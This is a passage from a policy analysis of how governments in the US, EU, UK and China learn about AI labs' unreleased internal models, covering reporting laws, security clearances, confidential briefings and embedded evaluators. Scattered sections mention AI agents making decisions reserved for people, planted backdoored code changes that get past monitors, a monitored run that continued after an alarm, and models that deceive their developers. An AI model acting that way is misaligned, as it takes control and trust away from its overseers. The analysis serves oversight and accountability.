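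The argument would then depend on what "essential" means. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A company that says this can't easily claim that its internal model is inessential to its products. Safe Superintelligence, which has no products on sale, could make the claim more convincingly.

The Act also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals, which treats small, controlled experiments more leniently than research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model that researchers deliberately train to be deceptive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps the lab use its chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect because some pure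 science is enormous (the Large Hadron Collider, for example) and basic research often ends up in products.

American labs might also avoid the Act altogether by keeping both a model and its output out of the EU. The Act can apply to a system that runs abroad if people use its output in the EU, for instance when a lab in California sends its European staff research that an internal model produced.

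Pistillo's reading is convincing in the ordinary case, where a lab's engineers in Dublin or Paris use the same internal coding agent as everyone else. It is much less convincing for a model that only a small team in California uses. Governments are also least likely to learn about that kind of model in other ways. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question.

### What Brussels would receive

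The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how a lab can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Under the code, a lab sends the AI Office a detailed Model Report when it places one of the most capable models on the market. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the lab's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures that would reveal almost nothing about any particular model.

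This is in tension with Kwon and Casper's view of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the lab should owe a Model Report for it too. The AI Office would then receive much more than Kwon and Casper expect, but only if it adopted this interpretation and the labs followed it.

Passages that Pistillo quotes from the code require a Model Report to cover how the model has been used, including in developing or evaluating other models, and to outline how the lab intends to develop it over the next six months. So even a report on a public model could give the AI Office a sense of what is happening inside the lab and what might come next.

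Articles 51 and 52 of the Act also require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the provider learns that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and labs plan training runs well ahead, so the notice could arrive before the model is finished. But whether this duty covers a model that the lab never means to sell depends on the same unsettled question of scope.

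The EU has stronger rules on incidents. Labs that sign the code must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which could include the theft of unreleased weights. SB 53 requires labs to report such a theft only if someone is hurt.

As a result, a European official might learn that someone had stolen an American company's best model before any law required the company to tell Washington. In practice, the company would be foolish not to tell the White House first.

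### From Brussels to a national leader

Information the AI Office receives stays within the European Commission unless someone has a reason to pass it on. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act doesn't give prime ministers a right to read Model Reports. National governments are slightly more likely to learn of serious incidents, because Article 55 requires labs to report them to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Those authorities are often market regulators several steps away from the head of government.

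Few EU leaders have a frontier lab at home. The main exception is the French president, because Mistral is based in Paris. Mistral would send any formal report on a model to EU regulators in Brussels, who might never share it with the French government. But Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has invested in the company, and the president's advisers could simply call its founders. The Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national security, so EU regulators might know nothing about a version that Mistral built for the French armed forces.

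### Britain depends on the labs, and on Washington

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry, so it can report to a minister, who can tell the prime minister. That is a shorter path than the one from California or Brussels, and the institute's staff test models themselves instead of relying on a company's summary. But companies choose whether to give them access before a model's release. The memoranda of understanding that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 didn't create a legal duty to hand over a model.

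The institute lost some of this access in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the United States had tested them, according to a Politico report of 24 September cited in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

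Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. This was one of two times in a month that the company declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American labs could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two reports came only 17 days apart, too short a time for Britain's knowledge of AI to become badly outdated. It is unclear how soon the institute received the models it had missed.

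The request from Washington may have helped American officials stay informed. Under the June order, a lab can decline to show the US government a new model, but it has a reason to submit the model quickly if it must wait for an American review before sharing it with Britain. The request is less reassuring for the British prime minister, because it was enough to interrupt the institute's access.

The reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. Britain's leading lab, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. If the White House made a similar request to Alphabet, a British prime minister could know less than American officials about a model built partly in London. There is no sign that this has happened.

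### China's rules stop at the company door

China's main regulation on the subject is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A model that DeepSeek used only for its own research would therefore be outside the measures, however capable it was.

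The state learns more once a company plans a public service. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 lets officials demand an explanation of the training data and of how the algorithm works.

Most of what labs must tell the Chinese government concerns the content their models generate. The national standard for generative AI services lists 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "socialist core values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. An official who read a complete filing would learn a lot about how the model handles politically sensitive questions, but might learn nothing about how well it can hack or do AI research.

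The Chinese state also has ways to find out that don't depend on a public launch. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law (2021) obliges companies to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security. If the Ministry of State Security asked a lab about an unreleased model, the lab could hardly refuse. But someone in the ministry would first have to think to ask. Kwon and Casper found much the same problem in the American bill.

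Communist Party organisations inside Chinese companies could in theory prompt the authorities to ask about an unreleased model. The Party's constitution requires an organisation wherever there are at least three full members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions it needs for its activities. In state-owned companies, the Party organisation discusses major business decisions. In private ones, its formal role is to carry out the Party's policies, see that the company obeys the law and protect the legitimate interests of everyone involved. Neither text requires it to report on new technology, and a Party secretary who works in human resources may not know what the engineers have trained.

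A government that invests in a company can get a seat on its board. In 2021 Reuters reported that a state-backed firm had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and could appoint one of its directors. ByteDance has since become one of China's leading AI developers. That director could ask about unreleased models, though the stake was widely seen as a way to supervise what ByteDance's apps showed people. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund and had no known state shareholder when it became famous in early 2025.

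China's rules on reporting security flaws might be the quickest way for its government to learn of a new model that is good at hacking. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. If a lab told Huawei about dozens of flaws in its routers, the ministry would soon have a clue that a new model existed. American officials get that kind of clue only from voluntary reports to the June order's clearinghouse.

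There is very little evidence that any of these channels has informed China's leaders about an unreleased model. The laws establish what the state could demand, but the best public evidence of actual contact is a few meetings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1, and attended another with Xi Jinping four weeks later. State media did not report whether he discussed any model still in development.

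Foreign governments may therefore overestimate how much Beijing knows about Chinese labs' unreleased models. If a lab hadn't mentioned a secret model and no ministry had asked about it, Xi Jinping could sincerely tell an American president that it didn't exist, and the president might not believe him.

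## What do security clearances and secrecy rules change?

A security clearance lets people at a lab receive government secrets, but it doesn't oblige the lab to tell the government anything. An engineer doesn't need a clearance to describe the company's own unclassified work to an official. Clearing more lab employees would therefore mainly increase what the labs know about the government.

The rules for American companies are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. To see classified information, an employee needs a personnel clearance, an official finding that the government can trust them with secrets up to a certain level. The levels, in order of how much damage a leak could do, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know",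 meaning that their work on a classified contract or programme requires that information. So a Top Secret clearance alone wouldn't entitle an OpenAI researcher to read the NSA's file on a Chinese model.

### How a lab gets cleared

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can work on classified contracts. It can't apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a genuine government purpose. A lab with no government customers would struggle to find a sponsor, and Safe Superintelligence appears to be such a lab. An agency can still give individuals access outside this system, so officials could brief the founder of such a lab.

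The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States, which rules out Google DeepMind's British company. Its senior manager, security officer and insider threat official all need clearances. Other directors and large shareholders must either get cleared or accept a formal board decision excluding them from the classified work.

The rule requires companies to request as few clearances as they can and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab's cleared staff are therefore mostly the people who work on its government contracts, and may not include the researchers who trained its newest model. The lab might have to send a cleared employee who can't answer the technical questions to a classified meeting about that model.

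In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That work probably requires more cleared staff. But each company chooses which model to supply, so officials who use one every day may know nothing about its successor.

### Foreign staff and foreign investors

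People who aren't US citizens can't get an ordinary clearance. In rare cases, the government grants them limited access if a contract urgently requires their unusual skills and no suitable American is available. Even then, they can't see Top Secret material, intelligence, or anything the United States hasn't agreed to release to their home country.

The citizenship requirement for security clearances excludes a large share of the people who build frontier models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, states in *Under the Radar* that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. It also says that perhaps half of all researchers at these companies are "unvetted Chinese nationals", which is hard to believe, since almost none of the foreign researchers could then be Indian, Canadian or European.

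Export controls can restrict foreign staff much more severely than clearance rules, because they can apply to the lab's own product. The America First Policy Institute recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. Commerce allowed selected partners to regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

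The Commerce letter reportedly named only those two models. A successor to Mythos had finished training by late June, according to reports the institute cites, and Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently use it freely.

Foreign money can also complicate a clearance. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. A companion rule in eCFR makes a company under foreign ownership, control or influence ineligible until it has adequate safeguards. What the government demands depends on the investor's power:

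- If the investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution shutting it out of classified information may be enough.
- If it can appoint one but doesn't control the company, the board may need at least one cleared American as an outside director.
- If it controls the company, it may have to hand its votes to cleared Americans, or accept a minority of board seats and a separate government review before the company sees the most sensitive material.

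Small stakes like those in the leading labs would probably fall under one of the first two. They could delay a clearance, but they don't prevent a lab from talking to the government about its own models.

### What a cleared lab has to report

A cleared company's reporting duties concern security. It must report suspicious approaches to its cleared staff, doubts about their reliability, changes in ownership and any loss of classified information. It has no duty to report research progress, so a cleared lab could double the abilities of its best model without having to tell the government.

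One of these duties could alert the government to the theft of an unreleased model. A cleared company must promptly tell the FBI in writing about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations, and the rule isn't limited to classified work. If a foreign intelligence service copied a cleared lab's unreleased model, the lab would have to report it, even though California's law might not require a report. The FBI would not necessarily learn what the model could do.

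The government generally can't classify a lab's own research, because it may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design, which the Energy Department can classify even if it was generated privately. If a model produced part of a bomb design by itself, the department could classify that output.

Clearances are most useful when AI models are tested for nuclear risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A lab can't grade such a test alone if the right answers are secret. Employees with clearances can learn what the government's experts found and fix the model, and the experts learn something about the model by testing it.

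### A threshold that labs may see only in part

The NSA's hacking tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model are classified. The unpublished framework built around them is unclassified, according to The Next Web, so officials could show an uncleared engineer the framework but not the threshold.

If the NSA tells a lab only that its model crossed the threshold, the lab doesn't know by how much. It then has little idea whether a modified version, or a smaller model still in training, would also cross it, so even a lab that is trying to cooperate could notify the government too late.

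The result is also hard to share inside the company. Under the industrial security rules, an email that paraphrases classified information is classified too. A cleared employee who learns the result may be unable to tell the uncleared researchers who decide what to train next.

A cleared company can object if it thinks an agency has classified something unnecessarily. If the agency doesn't answer a written challenge within 60 days, the company can ask the office that oversees its clearance for help, and after 120 days without a response it can go to an appeals panel. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can handle would more than double in those 120 days.

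If its real threshold is classified, the NSA could give labs an unclassified warning level below it. For example, it might ask them to call whenever a model beats Claude Mythos Preview on a well-known public hacking test. Officials would get more false alarms, but labs would know when to call, and foreign developers would learn little about the real threshold.

### Cleared staff and former officials at the labs

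Labs say little in public about how many of their employees hold security clearances. In January 2025, OpenAI gave a rare confirmation that some of its researchers do. It announced that its models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory and that researchers with clearances would advise on the safety of the work.

The labs' links to former officials are better documented. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council, whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned senior executives from OpenAI and Meta as lieutenant colonels.

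Former officials who join AI companies know which official to call and what that official will want to know, which could save weeks in an emergency. But a company director owes a duty to the company, so Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, can't simply pass its secrets to his former colleagues in government. The public record doesn't show whether any of these former officials have told the government about an unreleased model, or how often.

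### What protects a lab's secrets in government hands

A lab's main worry about reporting is usually commercial. A description of how it trained a model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their jobs. The act targets disclosure to outsiders, and Justice Department lawyers have said it generally lets agencies share such information with each other for official purposes. It therefore shouldn't stop the NSA from telling the White House what a lab has built.

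The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. This includes reports that an AI lab sends to the Commerce Department, but not the lab's own files. Under the act's fourth exemption, the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The company doesn't have to prove that publication would hurt it.

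That ruling gives a lab good reason to get a promise of confidentiality before it talks. Some of the most important warnings seem to have reached Washington through informal phone calls, which may leave the company with a weaker claim to confidentiality than a formal submission would. An agency must normally warn a company before releasing its confidential business records, so the lab would have a chance to object. Classified records are separately exempt, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the act doesn't cover the White House's National Security Council staff.

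Executive Order 14409 provides for further protection when the government gets early access to a covered model. The terms include limits on how officials may use what they learn and rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the Federal Register lists them only in outline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to spell them out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned developers, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that they would need to assess the safeguards before giving access, but a lab can't do this if it hasn't seen the framework.

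Limits on how the government uses a lab's information may matter more to the lab than limits on disclosing it. The government buys AI models, investigates the companies that make them and can restrict their exports. Andrew Ferguson, for example, is a vice chair of the SI Force and also runs the FTC. Unless the government clearly promises not to use a lab's warning as evidence in an investigation, the lab's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

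### What can slow information down inside government

Once an agency has tested a model, secrecy rules hinder the officials who need the results. A classified report must stay on secure computers and in approved rooms. An NSA analyst can't email it to the best outside expert on power grids, or even to a Commerce Department engineer who lacks the right clearance.

Some secrets have an extra layer of protection, often called a compartment. A person with a Top Secret clearance still can't read the material until the officials in charge of the compartment admit them. If the NSA put its hacking tests in a compartment, CAISI's engineers might be unable to compare the results with their own tests of the same model. The president can see anything, but has to know it exists to ask for it.

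An agency that produces a classified report can control whether other agencies share it. Executive Order 13526, the basic rule on classification, lets one agency pass classified information to another without asking the agency that wrote it, unless that agency has marked the report as needing its permission. Agencies have good reasons to use this marking when a report could expose a spy, but they can also use it to protect their influence.

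Unclassified findings can also become harder to find. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports were right, a State Department official who could once have read the results online would now have to know whom to ask for them.

CSET suggests that one body, such as CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control bureau, could receive sensitive reports and pass them to the agencies that need them. It acknowledges that the government may want to keep rivals uncertain about new capabilities for a time, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

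### One finding on its way to the president

Suppose a lab's testers let an unreleased model attack a copy of the software that controls electrical substations. The testers give the model access to the network and nine hours per attempt, and it takes control of the software in 3 of 20 attempts. The table shows how this finding might change on its way to the president.

| Where it is | How it might read | Who can judge it |
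|---|---|---|
| The lab's test team | With network access and nine hours per attempt, the model took control of a test copy in 3 of 20 attempts | The engineers who ran the test |
| The NSA | The model can take control of this software under some conditions | NSA engineers, if they have the model |
| The national security staff | An American model can take over substations | Perhaps no one, but they can call the NSA |
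| The president's daily brief | American AI can shut down a power grid | Probably no one in the room |

Each version fairly summarizes the one above it, but the last is badly wrong. A president who heard only the last version could easily make an exaggerated threat that a better-informed rival would ignore.

The first delay happens inside the lab, where managers and lawyers decide whether to tell anyone. They may want to repeat the test first or leave out details that reveal how the company works.

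The NSA is the best place in government to check the claim, because its engineers can run the model themselves if the lab provides it. But they may not know whether real substations have the same settings as the test copy. Experts at the Energy Department might be able to tell, but only if they have permission to see the result.

The national security staff have to fit the finding into a short paper alongside the diplomacy and the military options. The success rate is easy to cut, but without it, readers can't tell from "can take over substations" how many an attack is likely to take over. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, an attack on ten substations has about an 80% chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.8) and almost no chance of taking over all ten.

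The last step depends heavily on the president's habits. Beth Sanner, who briefed Trump during his first term, told The Cipher Brief that he took the daily brief orally two or three times a week, for 30 to 60 minutes each time. That came to one to three hours a week for all subjects. "But he didn't read," she said. The written brief also went to the vice president, the national security adviser and the chief of staff, so they may have read items that the president never heard.

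The limits on what intelligence agencies may collect about American companies needn't keep a lab's voluntary report out of the brief, because agencies may still collect information that a company agrees to provide.

Jay Clayton, whose office oversees the brief, is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a former federal prosecutor, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*. That background should help him question a chief executive closely, but he would need engineers to tell him whether a test result was meaningful. The June memorandum on AI and national security may eventually provide more of them. It required agencies to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government within 120 days, according to the White House.

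A lab's chief executive can also skip all these steps and speak directly to the president. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump announced the SI Force in October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before. A conversation like that is fast, and the president hears the executive's account firsthand. But no one independently checks that account, and the executive may have reasons to make a model sound more impressive, or less dangerous, than it is.

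### What Congress can find out

Members of Congress don't need clearances to receive classified information, but their staff do. The House and Senate intelligence committees have the strongest claim to it, because the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of the agencies' activities.

That duty covers what the agencies do, not what a private company has built. If the NSA tests an unreleased model, the committees can ask about the test, and General Rudd's account of Mythos to Senator Warner suggests this can work. If no intelligence agency has seen the model, the agencies may have nothing to report.

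Responsibility is also split among congressional committees. CAISI answers mainly to the committees for commerce and science, CISA to those for homeland security, and the NSA to those for intelligence and the armed forces. Any of these committees can invite a lab to testify or, if its rules allow, issue a subpoena. Agencies can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. But a committee would need to know roughly what to ask for, and Senator Budd's letter about CAISI relied on reports about a government agency's own work.

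Congress can write a reporting duty into law, which neither the agencies nor the SI Force can do. The SI Force is concentrating on what it can do under existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). The labs could meet a reporting duty without any new clearances if the reports covered only their own unclassified work.

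## What confidential briefings have been proposed, and would they work?

In a confidential briefing, a lab reports privately to named officials about its unreleased models. Researchers, senators and the head of one lab have proposed such briefings since 2025. Most of the proposals would give the government more information than it gets now, but few specify which official must read the report or what happens if the report is wrong.

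The basic argument for briefings is that officials who can watch internal models improve month by month have time to hire engineers, plan for emergencies and learn what the test results mean. If they hear nothing until a lab has built a superhuman AI researcher and its chief executive calls the president for help, they will have to do all of this in days, and will probably do it badly.

Events in the spring of 2026 partly support this argument, since Claude Mythos Preview alarmed senior officials even though Anthropic had warned them fairly promptly. Regular reports through 2025 might have corrected the belief that AI had reached a plateau, if someone senior had read them.

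### A system card before the model starts work

Stix and colleagues recommend that each lab set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide who may use a new internal model and what outsiders should learn about it. The board could consist of outside experts or a team from a government agency. When a model went into internal use, the board would send selected officials a system card.

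Officials would also receive the lab's rules on who may use the model, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and sometimes a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the job the lab has given it. The lab and the government would write a disaster plan together in case that argument proved wrong. The public would get only an outline, partly because detailed news of one lab's progress could make the others race harder.

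Under this scheme, officials would have had a system card for Mythos Preview on the first day of its internal use.

The weakness is that Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies. They want officials involved once internal deployment "has become a topic of national security interest", but officials can't judge that about a model they have never heard of, so the lab has to decide. They suggest offering labs benefits in return, such as better protection for data centres, access to energy or faster permits. Labs do want such benefits; in 2025 Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and quicker security clearances. But a lab that already has its power and permits would have less reason to keep briefing officials.

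### What would the report contain?

Charnock and colleagues sort the information labs should disclose into four categories. The table gives examples of each and adds how a head of government might use them.

| Category | What a lab would disclose | Possible use to a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, such as a jump in hacking ability | Deciding how much to threaten or deny |
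| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how closely people supervise them | Judging how soon the next model will arrive |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors its models, and whether it has tried to fool the monitors | Judging the chance of an accident on a foreign system |
| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids, and roughly how many employees have access | Judging the risk from insiders |

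A lab would publish a summary and give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. It would report at least every 90 days, and whenever its use of internal models changed significantly. It would write a full report after a large jump in ability, but might only have to confirm briefly when little had changed since the last report.

Charnock and colleagues name California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office as examples of regulators. Even a complete report to either one could fail to reach a head of government.

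Their priorities also suit a safety regulator better than a president. Only one of the four disclosures they would ask for first concerns what internal models can do that public ones can't. The others cover worrying behaviour, safeguards and human review of changes to the training system. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal models are running, how long each has been in use and the length of the tasks it works on. A president who might have to deny that a model exists would want those facts first.

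Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could understate its risks if nobody can check. They reply that labs have little incentive to mislead, because California makes them publish a safety framework that people can later hold against them. This isn't very reassuring for unreleased models, because a written record exposes a false statement only after someone learns the truth, and outsiders may never learn the truth about an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues also suggest giving outside evaluators more access, which is a stronger answer.

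They also warn that a lab that must disclose what it finds may avoid looking too hard, and suggest that confidentiality would help. For capabilities, disclosure rules would probably also need to require the tests themselves, since a lab that never ran a test can truthfully report no dangerous result.

### How much of the research is AI doing?

To estimate how long the country's lead will last, a leader needs to know how much of the labs' research is already being done by AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence on this depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that the recent disclosure laws don't focus on it.

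*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 23 November 2026) proposes a way to measure "handoff", the transfer from people to AI agents of research work, the review of that work and finally the decisions about it. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result.

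Pistillo and colleagues want a task force at CAISI to write a reporting standard quickly. (They call the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its new name.) Labs would then report to the government in confidence, put the information in the reports that state laws require, or both. Outside evaluators or officials would check the figures. The proposed measures include:

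- **Missed flaws.** Testers plant errors, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens.
- **Time to fix.** The lab records how long people take to deal with a problem after an agent causes it. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
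- **Agents' freedom.** The lab reports how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking.
- **Reserved decisions.** The lab lists the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run, and any case in which an agent made one anyway.

A sudden rise in the time to fix could warn the government that a lab was losing control. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, staff would need 100 weeks to review them at that rate. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a company could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough.

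Reviewers pay more attention when they suspect a planted-flaw test, so the lab's real miss rate is probably higher than the reported one.

A bigger limitation for a head of government is that measures of handoff show how the lab works, not how capable its model is. A cautious lab could keep people in charge of every decision while holding a model that can break into most military networks. The measures would help a president judge how fast American AI is advancing, but another part of the report would have to cover what the current model can do.

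### Would Congress require any of this?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closest to giving officials direct access to models. The Energy Department would demand a developer's code and model weights, and use its test results to draft containment and contingency plans. The bill also covers models that developers haven't released. But it would work much better if labs also had to tell the department when there was something new to ask about.

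Pistillo and colleagues mention two other bills that would create emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the homeland security secretary. Either secretary could hardly use these powers on a model they hadn't been told about. The FRONTIER Act would also require labs to have safety frameworks, but labs could meet that requirement without revealing any particular model.

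Another approach would require CAISI to test each model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, under one such plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a lab could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would still learn something from an unfinished test. The more serious problem is that the plan, like CAISI's current agreements, could miss models that a lab doesn't intend to release.

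Anthropic also drafted a confidential bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, according to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need detailed evidence from inside the lab to meet that standard. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision that would override some state laws.

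Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. The plan covers unreleased models. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei wants a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

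Those passages require a company to complete the assessment but don't name an official who must receive it. An agency with the power to stop internal deployments would presumably insist on seeing it. But a law could easily create that agency and still leave the president's staff to learn about unreleased models from the news.

The speed limit might help with briefings too. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab couldn't use a much stronger model to improve its future models, so officials would have time to examine the model before it began to speed up research. The limit wouldn't delay the hacking risk, since the lab could still use the model for other work.

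Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the testing and evaluation principles but thinks the waiting period is too short. The group estimates from its modelling that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland also expects bitter arguments over which models to block, because the science of measuring their risks is immature. Even so, Lifland would rather the government had the power to decide than the companies.

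White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. But Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wouldn't let a company escape liability just by following the federal rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. Sacks does have a point about costs, because a large lab can afford mandatory testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can.

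The objection is much weaker against a simple duty to report. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a lab has to compile a list of its internal models, and a company that trains models on this scale should be able to afford that.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator embedded in a lab could tell outsiders about an unreleased model without relying on the lab's account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can see those earlier stages, as well as the monitoring and security around the model.

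Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on other labs to do the same. By mid-October, six METR staff had employee-like access at Anthropic, which compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

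OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

There is already some evidence that outsiders find things the labs miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

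The access can also shrink. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR study as the most extensive independent assessment so far, but redactions covered most of its decisive evidence. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway through the study. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. *Apollo Research's Principles for Embedded Evaluations (2026)* adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings have to influence the lab's decisions.

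Evaluators might also fail to measure what a president needs to know. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that they cover at least three subjects: how the lab monitors its agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. These priorities are sensible for preventing accidents, but an evaluator could cover all three thoroughly without measuring how well the model hacks or how far ahead it is of the public model.

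Officials can read whatever evaluators publish, but only after any redactions and delays, and the missing passages may be the ones that matter most. It is unclear whether the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI are also allowed to warn the White House privately. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating a serious concern and treats disclosure as one of seven questions that each arrangement has to settle. A one-sentence contract clause naming a government contact would settle the disclosure question.

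Senators could also ask evaluators to testify in a closed session. On 30 September, Apollo's chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI models that deceive their developers (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*), some weeks before OpenAI announced Apollo as one of its assessors. An evaluator who has seen a lab's confidential work would have to be more careful in an open hearing.

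*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the comparison with banking because bank examiners have influence through a regulator that can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such regulator behind it. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to make a lab change course, but it matters less if their job is to inform the government, which requires only access and permission to talk. Evaluators still depend on the lab's goodwill for both, though a law could require labs to grant them.

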